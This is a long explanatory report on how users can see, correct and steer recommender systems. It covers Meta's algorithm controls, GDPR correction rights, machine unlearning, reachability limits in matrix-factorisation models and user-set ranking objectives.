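Facebook introduced plain-language controls in October 2026. Users can add or remove topics in the system's estimate of their interests and type requests into a chatbot prompt, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested". The answer can clarify what the button leaves unclear, since a person who rejects a recipe video might dislike the dish, the presenter or cookery in general.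 Meta promises that recommendations will adapt within the same session, according to Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*.

With "Dear Algo" on Threads, Meta's text-based network, a user writes a public post that begins with those two words and says what they want to see more or less of. The feed then adjusts for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Others can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Social Media Today reports that users can view their active requests, and PhoneArena adds that they can delete a request early. "Your Algo", which followed on June 16, 2026, made requests private and let users choose a period of one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article.

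| Control | What it shows | What the user can do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Summary of inferred topics, labels on some posts | Add topics, ask for more or less | No period stated |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Inferred topics | Add or remove topics, type requests, answer follow-up questions | No period stated |
| Dear Algo (Threads) | The user's active requests, a note on resulting posts | Ask publicly for more or less, repost others' requests | Three days |
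| Your Algo (Threads) | The user's own request | Ask privately for more or less | One, three or seven days |

Only the Instagram and Facebook tools involve data validation in the full sense, because they show people what the system has inferred. A Threads request adds temporary data that the user supplies and leaves the existing inferences unchanged. This suits someone who wants more basketball during a play-off, but it is much less suitable for someone recovering from an eating disorder who wants fewer posts about dieting. Their request would last a week at most, and until June they would have had to make it in public.

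A Dear Algo request expires after three days, but it may still affect later recommendations because the behaviour it prompted stays in the user's history. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, explains that if people engage with lots of the posts they asked for, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing such posts. Hayes also says that Threads rejects some requests, for instance when it doesn't have enough content on the subject or when its rules forbid recommending the material.

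The tools' omissions matter more than their time limits. Instagram's summary gives topics but no scores, and Instagram doesn't describe any way to see which behaviour led to a topic, so a user can't trace an error to its source as they could in Kay's design. The company also doesn't say whether removing a topic deletes the viewing records behind it or just overrides them. The list can't be everything the recommender uses, either. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes multiple models whose input signals change frequently.

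Instagram users can't ask the tool for fewer advertisements or for more posts from accounts they follow, according to Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026). Meta offers other ways to get some of this, and its page *User Control* lists a chronological feed of followed accounts, a 30-day pause on suggested posts and separate settings for political and sensitive content. But a topic list can't help someone who wants to see friends' posts more often in a personalised feed, because that preference isn't about topics.

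Meta's description of an older button gives a hint of what happens after a user responds. Selecting "Show More" temporarily raises the ranking score of a reel and others like it, the company explained in a statement that Social Media Today quotes. That is an adjustment to the ranking, and the user has no way of knowing how large it is or when it wears off. (Feedback buttons on other platforms have sometimes had little measurable effect.)

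### Seeing the data and feeling in control

An editable profile gives people information and a way to act on it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They built a mock news site and had 55 people choose between pairs of headlines written by ChatGPT, which left 12 headlines of roughly equal interest to Democrats and Republicans. Participants in the main experiment would first state their politics, so that the list would seem personal to them, and then go through one of five versions of the site:

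- no explanation and no control
- a cookie notice about the use of their data, which they could only read
- the notice with a choice to accept or decline
- the read-only notice, followed by a choice of how much of their news the algorithm should recommend
- the notice with both choices

Everyone would end up with the same 12 headlines. Those who declined the cookies would see a note that the selection was random.

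The plan called for 500 participants, or about 100 for each version. Comparing the first two versions would show whether a notice that people can only read makes them feel more in control, and the other three would show what a choice adds. But the cookie notice offers limited transparency because it lists types of data without showing people their own. Even a clear result would not show how people react to a full profile they can read but not edit.

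Showing everyone the same headlines keeps differences in content from influencing the ratings, but it also means the controls have no effect. A participant who asks for no algorithmic news gets the same list as one who asks for only algorithmic news. The design therefore measures only participants' sense of agency over the list.

Members of the same group later asked what people would want from richer controls. For *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, they built a clickable mock-up of TikTok and discussed it with 19 people in 75-minute video calls. Two of its features directly concern data validation. The data-usage indicator is a coloured icon on each post. Hovering over it shows which kind of data, such as demographics or past interactions, contributed most to the recommendation, and roughly what share it contributed. The Data Diary logs what people did, such as searching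 for something or skipping a video, and connects it with later changes in what they saw. The mock-up also had sliders for how much each kind of data should count and a setting to favour recent or long-term behaviour.

On a five-point scale, participants gave the recommenders they normally used an average of 2.95 for transparency and 2.77 for control. They gave the mock-up 4.63 and 4.51. The differences are large, but they compare years of everyday use with a guided tour of something new. The mock-up had no recommender behind it, so participants couldn't test whether the sliders worked as labelled. Participants were recruited through personal contacts. Twelve were students, and most of the others worked in technology, research or design.

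Participants' comments about the diary are more useful than the averages. Five found it informative, and one compared it to an app for tracking spending. Five felt watched or wanted to rebel. The most common criticism, also from five people, was that they could read the diary but not act on it. They wanted to edit or delete entries, or stop particular ones from affecting their feed. The diary disclosed much more than a cookie notice does, but some people still wanted control. Participants agreed that knowing nothing about the system was the worst case, but one said that disclosure without control gave only an "illusion of control".

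People also disagreed about the indicator. Some liked seeing their adjustments reflected in the feed, while others thought it would be a nuisance when they just wanted to browse. A working version would also have to calculate the percentages, which a mock-up can avoid, and there is no single correct way to do it. Suppose a model recommends a video only when the user's age and search history both match. Removing either one removes the recommendation, so either could be given 100% of the credit. A designer can split the credit 50/50, but another reasonable convention would give a different percentage, so users who take the figure as a measurement will read too much into it.

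One participant said that having so many controls made her think less about whether companies were selling her data and more about how to tweak her feed. This is only one person's remark, but it describes a way data controls could benefit a platform.

### Rights to see and correct

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in the European Union to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, including data that a settings page doesn't show. They are also entitled to information such as why the organisation uses the data and, if it came from elsewhere, its source. Article 16 entitles them to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own.

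These rights cover inferences only if the inferences count as personal data. The regulation defines personal data as "any information relating to" an identifiable person, but the EU's Court of Justice has not always read that definition the same way. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the legal analysis in their files. The court held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not, partly because an applicant could not check the analysis for accuracy and have it corrected. By that reasoning, the less a person can check a conclusion, the weaker their claim to see it, which would make it harder for users to see their interest scores.

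The court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak had failed an accountancy exam in Ireland and asked for his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because the definition covers opinions and assessments as long as they relate to the person. An interest score that a recommender attaches to a user's account and uses to choose what that user sees seems to fit this definition easily. In their guidelines on profiling, European data protection authorities likewise apply the right of rectification to a profile or score as well as to the data used to produce it.

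Getting a score corrected is harder. The court said in *Nowak* that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and that a candidate can't use the right of rectification to improve wrong answers after the exam. He could use it if somebody had mixed up the scripts, or if the comments didn't record what the examiner thought. A job site could similarly argue that a score of 0.73 accurately records what its model calculated. An example in the authorities' guidelines helps the site. If a computer system puts a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease, the profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never develops it.

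I think most readers would agree that the nurse has the stronger case when the site presents the score as a fact about her wishes. If the site lists her as "interested in logistics" and she is not, the entry is wrong for its purpose. Her case is weaker if the site describes the score as a likelihood of clicking. She could still ask the site to record that she opened the adverts on her brother's behalf, but Article 16 doesn't specify how a model that takes numbers as input should use a written statement.

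Article 15 of the GDPR also lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, and suggested that an explanation might cover how far different data would have changed the result. A person needs this information to decide which entries are worth correcting, but few film or video recommendations will have effects serious enough for the right to apply.

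Article 17 of China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, requires providers to give users a function for choosing or deleting the tags about their personal characteristics that the service uses for recommendations. Users therefore don't have to make a formal request and wait for a reply, as they might under the GDPR. But this requirement applies only to tags, and a service that represents its users mainly as unnamed vectors may have few tags that reveal much about how it works. The article also doesn't require providers to show how strongly each tag affects recommendations.

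### What deletion leaves behind in the model

Even completely deleting the nurse's clicks from her profile may not undo what the model learned from them. Suppose a very simple model records how often people who open warehouse adverts also open adverts for delivery drivers. If 1,000 people opened warehouse adverts and 400 of them, including the nurse, also opened driver adverts, the rate is 0.400. Without her it would be 399 out of 999, or about 0.399, a difference nobody would notice. One person matters much more when the combination is rarer. If the rate came from two people out of four, removing one of those two would lower it from a half to a third.

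In a real model, each training example changes many parameters slightly, and later examples change them again from their new values, so an engineer can't subtract one example's contribution as they could from a count. The clicks may affect the nurse more than other people if the site has learned a vector for her. Deleting them from her history doesn't change that vector until the site recomputes it.

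Regular retraining solves part of the problem if the company removes deleted records from the training data and trains the model from scratch. If it starts from last week's parameters to save time, the deleted records can still have some influence on the new model.

Machine unlearning aims to produce, without retraining everything, a model that is statistically the same as one trained without the deleted record. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) split the training data into shards, train a model on each and combine the results. A deletion then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained the record. Recommenders learn from similarities between people, so they work less well when similar people are scattered randomly across shards. In *Recommendation Unlearning*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022) therefore group similar users or items together and learn how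 much weight to give each model when combining them.

If the data is split into ten equal shards, one deletion requires retraining on about a tenth of it. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Twenty random deletions will affect an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9^20), or nearly nine, of the ten shards. A large platform that gets thousands of requests a day would have to retrain everything if it handled them in daily batches. Faster methods estimate how the parameters would have differed without the record and adjust them directly, but for complex models the result is an approximation.

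Unlearning also removes less than people might expect. Even if the model unlearned every one of the nurse's clicks, she could still see warehouse jobs, because other people with similar profiles clicked on them. If she is worried that the model has inferred something about her, such as her sex, deleting individual records may not help, since many of the remaining records support the same inference. *Making Users Indistinguishable* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by altering the learned user vectors to make a chosen attribute harder to predict from them, while trying to preserve recommendation quality.

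She would have no good way to confirm any of this from her feed, and access to the model might not be enough either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows that training can produce the same parameters with or without a particular record, so nobody can prove from the finished model alone that the company removed the record's influence. An auditor would have to check the procedure the company followed.

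## How far corrected data can change recommendations

The nurse could correct every wrong entry in her profile and still never see a particular vacancy at the top of her list. Corrections change the model's input, but the model determines which lists any input can produce. Some items may never rank first for any user, regardless of what is in the user's profile.

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, turned this into a question with a definite answer. They call an item reachable for a user if some permitted change to the user's ratings would cause the system to recommend it. To find out, one solves this problem:

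minimise cost(r, r₀) over all permitted r, subject to: r leads the system to recommend item i

Here r₀ is the user's current set of ratings, r is a changed set, and the cost function measures how far apart they are. The interface determines which changes are permitted. One service may let users revise all their old ratings, while another may only let them react to new recommendations. If no permitted r would get the item recommended, the item is unreachable for that user.

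Two measures follow from this definition. Recourse is the share of unseen items that a given user can reach. Availability is the share of items that at least one user can reach, so an item can be available even if most users cannot reach it.

Both measures also count ratings that the user doesn't mean. Someone might get a documentary recommended only by giving one star to a thriller they loved. Reachability therefore often overstates what a person can reach by making only truthful corrections.

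### Why some items can never come first

Dean and colleagues work mainly with matrix factorisation, a classic method that learns a vector for each user and each item. The number of entries in each vector is the model's dimension. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For a user at (2, 1) and a film at (0.5, 3), the predicted rating is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4.

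Take four films that a user has not seen: a thriller at (1, 0), a musical at (0, 1), a documentary at (−1, −1) and a western at (0.2, 0.2). (The genres are only there to tell the films apart.) A user at (x, y) gets a predicted score of x for the thriller, y for the musical, −x − y for the documentary and 0.2x + 0.2y for the western. Here are the scores for three users:

| User vector | Thriller | Musical | Documentary | Western |
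|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −0.4 |

The western doesn't come first for any of them, and it can't come first for anyone whose vector isn't zero. If x + y is positive, the larger of x and y is at least half of that sum, while the western scores a fifth of it. If x + y is negative, the documentary has a positive score and the western a negative one. If x + y is exactly 0, the western scores 0, and either the thriller or the musical scores more. Correcting the user's data only changes x and y, so no correction can put the western ahead of everything else.

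The general reason is that the western's vector is a weighted average of the other three:

(0.2, 0.2) = 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, −1)

Its score is therefore the same weighted average of their scores, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it.

If the films are pins in a board, their convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Here the hull is a triangle with the thriller, the musical and the documentary at its corners and the western inside. A film at a corner lies further out in some direction than all the others, and a user whose vector points in that direction will see it first. So if a system recommends one item at a time, the available items are exactly those at the corners. Availability here is three out of four, or 75%.

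The result is less restrictive when the system shows several items. The user at (0, 1) would see the western second. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) gives a similar example of an item inside the hull that ranks second. Watching films also changes the hull, because the system recommends only unseen ones. After a user watches the thriller, the western is a corner of the remaining triangle, and the user would see it first if they were at (1, 0).

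Many systems also add a fixed bonus to each item's score, often to reflect how highly people tend to rate it. An item inside the hull can then come first if its bonus is large enough compared with those of the items around it. If the western had a bonus of 0.1 and the other films had none, the western would score 0.12 for a user at (0.1, 0) and the thriller would score 0.10. But the western would come first only for users whose estimated tastes are very weak.

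### How fixed ratings limit a user

Being at a corner makes an item available to somebody, but a particular user may be unable to move their vector to the right place. In matrix factorisation, the system chooses the user vector that best reproduces the person's ratings, usually with a small penalty that pulls its numbers towards zero. Dean and colleagues write the result as

p = v₀ + B·a

where p is the user's vector, v₀ is the part that comes from ratings the user can't change, a is the list of ratings they can change, and B is a matrix that depends on the rated films. The fixed ratings anchor the vector at one point, and the changeable ones determine the directions in which it can move.

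Suppose the user has rated two other films, a heist film at (1, 0) and an opera film at (0, 1). Ratings run from one to five stars in half-star steps, and the system subtracts the midpoint, 3, so they range from −2 to 2. If the penalty is small enough to ignore, the user's vector is made up of these two adjusted ratings. The user gave the heist film 4.5 stars and the opera film 3.5, and can change only the opera rating. Their vector is therefore (1.5, 0.5), which ranks the thriller first.

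The user can now move only along the line (1.5, t), with t between −2 and 2. The musical ranks first only if t is above 1.5, and the smallest change that achieves this is raising the opera film to five stars, a change of 1.5 stars. The documentary scores −1.5 − t, which is never more than 0.5, so it can't rank above the thriller. This user has recourse to two of the four unseen films.

If they could also change the heist film's rating, they could give both films one star, which would move them to (−2, −2) and put the documentary first. But they would have to say they disliked a film they liked. It would be better to exclude the heist film from their data. The first number in their vector would then fall to 0, and if they disliked the opera film, giving it one star would be enough to put the documentary first. So for this user, the right to exclude a record achieves something that truthful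 correction does not.

To move freely in a model with d dimensions, a user must be able to change the ratings of at least d sufficiently different films. Someone with 50 ratings can therefore move in at most 50 independent directions in a 512-dimensional model. Dean and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the average difficulty of getting an item recommended. This limit is higher for users whose vectors lie far from most items and for those whose changeable ratings all concern similar items.

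### Film ratings

Dean and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training models on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the recommendation site MovieLens. Checking exactly which films can appear in a list of several recommendations would have taken too much computation, so they used a shortcut. For each film, they set the user's vector equal to the film's vector and checked whether the film made the list.

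Any film that passes this test is available, but a film that fails may be available too. For example, a user at (0.2, 0.2) gets 0.2 for both the thriller and the musical but only 0.08 for the western, so the western fails the test for a list of two, even though it ranks second for the user at (0, 1). The percentages from this test are therefore minimums.

In the smallest model, with 16 dimensions, about 60% of the films passed for users with fewer than 100 films in their history. In models with 256 or 512 dimensions, about 99% passed, even for the shortest lists. The films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings, although some unpopular films passed and some popular ones failed. This pattern could reinforce itself, because people are unlikely to rate a film the system never recommends. A smaller test on music from Last.fm gave similar results, but the pass rate in small models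 was even lower and the link to popularity was less consistent.

Whether bigger models give users more recourse depends on which ratings users can change. When users could edit their whole history, bigger models gave more recourse only to those who had rated many films. As histories grew, recourse quickly reached its maximum in small models but kept increasing in large ones. When users could only rate five new films and their old ratings were fixed, smaller models gave them more recourse. Users could also reach slightly more films if the five were chosen at random than if they were the system's top picks. These user results come from 100 people and the 1,000 most-rated films. They assume that people can give any rating between 0 and 5, so they probably overstate what users can reach.

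A company that looks only at accuracy might not notice any of this. Ohsaka and Togashi found pairs of models that ranked films about equally well but differed substantially in how much of the catalogue they ever recommended. At the extreme, a one-dimensional model can produce only two rankings, from most to least popular or the reverse.

### When recommendations are partly random

Many recommenders add some randomness to try out items they are unsure about. Almost any item can then appear, so checking whether an item is reachable reveals little. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021) therefore measure how high a user can push the probability of seeing an item, in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*. In their model, the chance of recommending item i is proportional to e^(β·sᵢ), where sᵢ is the item's score and β sets how strongly the system favours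 high scores. At β = 0 every item is equally likely, and as β grows the system comes closer to always choosing the item with the highest score.

With β = 1 and the four films, a user at (5, 0) has about a 98% chance of getting the thriller. The highest chance any user can have of getting the western is about 26%, barely above the 25% from a random pick. To reach it, a user needs a vector near (0.23, 0.23), which records almost no taste.

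Randomness can expose people to an item without giving them any control over whether they see it. Curmei and colleagues separate exposure from control by measuring lift, which is the highest probability of being recommended an item that a user can achieve, divided by the probability if they do nothing. Less random systems generally gave more lift in their tests. But lift can be misleading when the starting probability is tiny, because no user would notice an increase from 0.0001% to 0.1%, even though it is a thousandfold lift.

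They also compared matrix factorisation with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar items. When users did nothing special, a film's average rating correlated strongly with its chance of being recommended (0.87 for matrix factorisation and 0.95 for the neighbour model). When users made the best possible changes, the correlation fell to 0.57 for matrix factorisation but only to 0.94 for the neighbour model. In the neighbour model, the advantage of highly rated films doesn't depend on what users do, so no interface for correcting ratings would remove it.

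The neighbour model also gave people little influence if they could only rate the films it was about to recommend, because those films were similar to one another. People had much more influence when they could edit old ratings. Curmei and colleagues suggest that a service could use such results to design its interface, for instance by adding a sidebar that encourages people to re-rate items from their history.

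Their most encouraging result is a proof that adding one dimension to a matrix-factorisation model can make every item reachable without changing any of its current predictions, so accuracy doesn't have to suffer. Each item gets an extra number that makes all the vectors equally long, which puts every item at a corner. In the example, the thriller becomes (1, 0, 1), the musical (0, 1, 1), the documentary (−1, −1, 0) and the western roughly (0.2, 0.2, 1.39). Users start with 0 as their third number, so their scores stay the same. But a user who can reach (0.2, 0.2, 1.39) gets scores of about 2.0 for the western and 1.6 for the thriller and the musical.

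The user needs at least three ratings that they can change and that are sufficiently different to get there, and the proof assumes that they can give ratings of any size. The proof also doesn't show that the model's predictions will still be good after the user has moved.

### Change over time and the effect of other users

All of this concerns a single round of changes, but people use recommenders for years. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines two versions of reachability over several steps. Past reachability measures how likely the system would be to recommend a given item now if the user had rated the items they saw over the last k steps differently. Future reachability measures how likely that recommendation would be if the user could choose their ratings over the next k steps, while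 the system chose what to show them in response.

One example is a user whose feed is full of cat videos. If reacting less favourably to cat videos in the past would have produced a more varied feed, the narrowness comes at least partly from the user's behaviour. If the user now starts watching dog videos and the feed still shows only cats, the user lacks agency over it.

Other users' ratings also affect a user's recommendations, because in matrix factorisation they help determine the item vectors. If new ratings from other users moved the western from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.6), it would become a corner, and a user at (1, 1) would see it first without having changed anything. Sharma and colleagues call this effect instability and measure it as how much one user's recommendation probabilities change if another user edits their own ratings in the most disruptive way possible. A user with high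 reachability and high instability can steer their own recommendations, but another user can also change them.

In tests on a million MovieLens ratings, both reachability and instability were higher over five steps than over one. Most pairs of users had an instability close to 0 or close to 1, so a given stranger could typically change a person's recommendations either hardly at all or almost completely. A recurrent neural network, which reads ratings as a sequence, gave users less reach than matrix factorisation but made their recommendations more stable against other people's edits. Tests on one data set and two models are too few to show that this trade-off is general.

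### What carries over to larger models

Reachability is defined for any recommender, but the geometry applies only to some. Ohsaka and Togashi point out that most neural recommenders still compute their final scores with a dot product. In those systems, an item inside the hull still can't come first unless it has a bonus. But the equation p = v₀ + B·a no longer holds, because a neural network doesn't turn ratings into a vector so simply. There may be no ratings that produce the vector an item needs, so even an item at a corner of the hull may be unreachable.

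Large systems often use dot products to retrieve candidates, and an item doesn't have to come first to be retrieved. An item inside the hull can easily be among the top thousand. The model's dimension still limits how many different sets of items can be retrieved together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, built a simple document-search test around this limit, and even state-of-the-art models failed it. If a second model then ranks the candidates by processing user and item data together, the hull result doesn't apply to that ranking.

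Some newer recommenders are limited in a different way. They give each item a code of several parts and generate the next recommendation's code one part at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence. An item's score is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so items whose codes begin in the same way share much of their score. Hou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness Limits of Autoregressive Semantic ID Generation in Generative Recommendation*, found that the correlation between two such items' scores across users was close to 1 when their codes differed only in the last part, and above 0.8 when they differed in the last two. If the model ranks one of these items above the other for one person, it will probably do the same for everyone, so a user who prefers the lower-ranked item will find it hard to reverse the order by correcting their data.

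These systems also save time by keeping only a limited number of partial codes at each step. Dropping a partial code removes every item whose code starts with it, and no later ranking step can bring those items back (*Understanding Semantic IDs*, 2026). In *Beyond Semantic IDs*, Sun, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a list of 100 recommendations included the film a MovieLens user rated next. It did so 26% of the time for the least popular quarter of films and 69% for the most popular quarter. The figures were 26% and 70% for an alternative that scores every film directly, so the codes don't seem to be the main reason for the gap. The test also doesn't measure reachability, since nobody changed any ratings.

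The recommendations users can reach also depend on which controls they have. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt, simulated with MovieLens data, to make one user's film recommendations resemble those of another, randomly chosen user. Filters for genre and decade already closed much of the gap. Adding requests in ordinary language cut the remaining distance by 30% for pairs who started out similar and by up to about 45% for pairs who started far apart. A language model wrote the requests with access to the target list, which real users wouldn't have.

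Such a request adds a new term to each film's score rather than correcting the user's data. The term works like the fixed bonus above, except that the user influences its size. It could lift an item inside the hull to first place even when no correction of the ratings would.

### Why users cannot work out their own limits

For matrix factorisation, a company can solve the reachability problem quickly with standard software. The calculation requires the vectors and bonuses of every competing item, the rule that turns ratings into a user vector, and any filters the system applies before ranking. An interface for correcting data normally shows none of these, so users can't do the calculation themselves.

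Users can experiment with edits to their data. If an edit brings up the item they want, the item is reachable. If it doesn't, they have learned very little, because another edit might have worked. A person who has rated 50 films on a ten-step scale has 10^50 possible sets of ratings for those films alone. Dean and colleagues note that testing a sample of changes on a closed model gives only a lower bound on what people can reach. Such a test can't distinguish an item that is hard to reach from one that is impossible to reach.

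There are more efficient ways to search from the outside. Sharma and colleagues tested one that changes the ratings slightly, observes how the recommendation probability responds, and uses this to choose the next change. It increased users' reach, though by less than a method with access to the model's internals. For instability, the two methods did equally well. But the search needs many trials and a good estimate of the probabilities, whereas an ordinary user sees one list at a time on an account whose history changes with every attempt. (Independent auditors of closed models have some of the same problems.)

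A good result from a company's own calculation may still mean little to users. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that the best strategies in their framework would require full knowledge of the model's internals. A service could truthfully report that 99% of its films are reachable even if hardly anyone would ever find the combination of ratings needed to reach them.

It would be more useful to tell people which changes would work. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) describes ACCENT, a method that finds the smallest set of past interactions whose removal would replace the top recommendation with a chosen alternative. The service could then tell a user that it recommended one film because they liked two others, and name the film it would have recommended otherwise. The method uses the model itself to estimate the effect of each removal,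 so the company would have to run the method or give someone else access to the model. It also takes its alternatives from items already near the top of the list, so it wouldn't tell a user how to get a much lower-ranked film recommended, or whether any correction could do that.

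## Choosing what the recommender optimises

Correcting a person's data changes what a recommender predicts about them, but not how it uses those predictions. Even if the nurse's profile were perfect, the job site would still sort her list by whatever it is designed to maximise, which might be clicks. She may want it sorted by something else, such as her chance of getting each job.

### Topics and objectives

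"More baseball" and "rank by what I will later judge worthwhile" are both requests to change a feed, but they work differently. The first asks the recommender to favour posts about one subject. The second asks it to judge every post, whatever the subject, by a new standard. Take four posts on a feed that ranks by predicted clicks:

| Post | Will click | Clicks, plus 0.10 for baseball | Worth the time |
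|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a brawl at a baseball game | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Politicians trading insults | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Analysis of a pitcher's season | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Essay on medieval trade | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

Asking for more baseball moves the pitching analysis above the politicians, but the brawl stays on top because the feed still ranks baseball posts by clicks. Ranking by "worth the time" instead puts the analysis first, the essay second and the brawl last.

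Most platform controls, including Meta's "Your Algorithm", let users adjust only topics. Instagram tested more features in June 2026, but Hutchinson (2026) found in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that these did not meet some of users' biggest requests.

Topic controls are easier for a platform to offer than ranking by later judgement, because it can label a post as baseball once and any user can see whether the label is right. Ranking by later judgement requires data on what people later think, and Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have few signals of this kind compared with clicks and likes. Platforms probably also have a commercial reason to prefer topic controls. Companies typically choose their ranking weights through A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions. A new objective would replace those weights for the whole feed, whereas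 a topic request leaves them unchanged.

### Switching between algorithms

The simplest way to offer a deeper choice is to run several recommenders and let people pick one. The film site MovieLens began doing this in November 2014. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) followed 3,005 existing users for about five months. The site gave each user a random starting algorithm and pointed out the control for changing it. The options were named after role-playing game characters. The Peasant used average ratings, the Bard used points that users gave to groups of films, the Warrior used ratings of similar films, and the Wizard used matrix factorisation.

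About a quarter of the users (748) switched algorithms at least once, while the rest kept the one they had been randomly assigned. Of those who switched, 539 settled on a different algorithm from the one they started with. Most switchers tried a few options early on and then left the setting alone. They made a median of three changes, although one user made 7,296 of the 11,423 recorded changes. The Wizard was the most common final choice, followed by the Warrior. Among people who switched, the starting algorithm had no measurable effect on their final choice.

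Ekstrand and colleagues couldn't predict which algorithm a person would prefer from their rating history or from the accuracy, popularity or diversity of their lists, which is a good argument for letting people choose. The result also fits the hypothesis in *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* (Harper, Xu and colleagues, 2015) that any algorithm will suit some users' expectations better than others.

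But these users could choose only the method the recommender used, not its objective. All four algorithms predicted how a user would rate each film, and the site then sorted the films by a blend of 90% predicted rating and 10% recent popularity, which nobody could change. The choice was also poorly informed, because the researchers withheld the technical details and described both the Warrior and the Wizard as "based on ratings". *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) still lists four algorithms on the site and gives the Warrior's method as the default, even though more of the users who switched had settled on the Wizard.

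### Weights that users set

Sliders that set the ranking weights let users choose the objective itself. In *Looks Can Be Deceiving*, Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto (2023) tested whether people's settings match their behaviour. In each of eight sessions, 106 participants saw two lists of films. One ranked films only by relevance, meaning how well they fitted the person's predicted taste. The other balanced relevance, novelty and diversity using three weights that added up to 1. Participants picked films they would consider watching that night, rated both lists, and could then move the sliders.

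People picked 37% of the films on the relevance-only lists, but only 19% or 26% of those on the mixed lists, depending on which of two methods made them. They also rated the relevance-only lists higher, at 3.2 stars out of five against 2.3 and 2.7. Within the mixed lists, they tended to pick the less diverse films. On a scale from 0 to 1, the films one method showed had an average diversity of 0.79, and the films people picked from them averaged 0.69. For the other method, the figures were 0.66 and 0.52. People who gave diversity a high weight liked the mixed lists less than people who gave it a low weight did, yet they showed no sign of lowering that weight.

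Dokoupil and colleagues lean towards the simplest explanation, that people overstate their wish for diversity, but they also consider others. Eight sessions in a row may be too few to learn what a slider does. Participants may also have understood "diversity" differently from the system's measure, which was based on how differently other people had rated the films. When participants said that their recommendations were diverse, the films differed mainly in being newer and less popular, which is closer to the system's measure of novelty. The starting weights were also the system's estimates from a few films that each person had picked, so participants who never moved the sliders had not stated what weights they wanted.

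One result points the other way. People who took an above-median share of their early picks from the mixed lists rated later lists higher (2.92 stars against 2.61), although they picked about as many films. Dokoupil and colleagues conclude that accepting varied recommendations early makes people more satisfied later. That may be true, but half of the later lists were also mixed, so people who already liked mixed lists would have given higher ratings anyway.

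### Re-ranking a finished list

Diversity is awkward to express as a weight on each item because it depends on what else is in the list. A common solution is to let the model score the films as usual and then build the final list one film at a time. At each step, a method called maximal marginal relevance picks the film with the highest value of

λ·(predicted appeal) − (1 − λ)·(similarity to the closest film already chosen)

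Suppose the list already contains one thriller. A second thriller has an appeal of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to the first, and a documentary has an appeal of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. With λ at 1, the second thriller comes next. With λ at 0.5, the second thriller scores 0.05 and the documentary scores 0.25, so the documentary comes next. A user could set λ with a slider.

The system in *Beyond Centralization* lets users switch between personalised and diverse rankings. Over 53 days, 22 participants clicked on 65.4% of recommendations in the personalised mode and 62.1% in the diverse mode, and they changed their settings 248 times. The paper concludes that users prefer personalisation when they have an explicit choice, but the figures don't really support this. With 1,867 recommendations in total, the gap of 3.3 percentage points is at most about one and a half standard errors, so chance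 could easily explain it. Clicks are also an odd way to judge the diverse mode, since people may turn it on to see things they don't usually click on. The time people spent in each mode would be more informative.

### Models that take the objective as an input

A newer approach makes the objective an input to the model. *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that adapt to a new objective without retraining, and sorts them by whether they change the model's inputs, parameters or outputs. CMR changes the parameters using a hypernetwork, a second neural network that adjusts the recommender to a given set of preference weights, such as 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for diversity. PadiRec starts with models trained for many different preference weights. It uses them to train a diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images, to produce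 suitable parameters for any weights someone requests.

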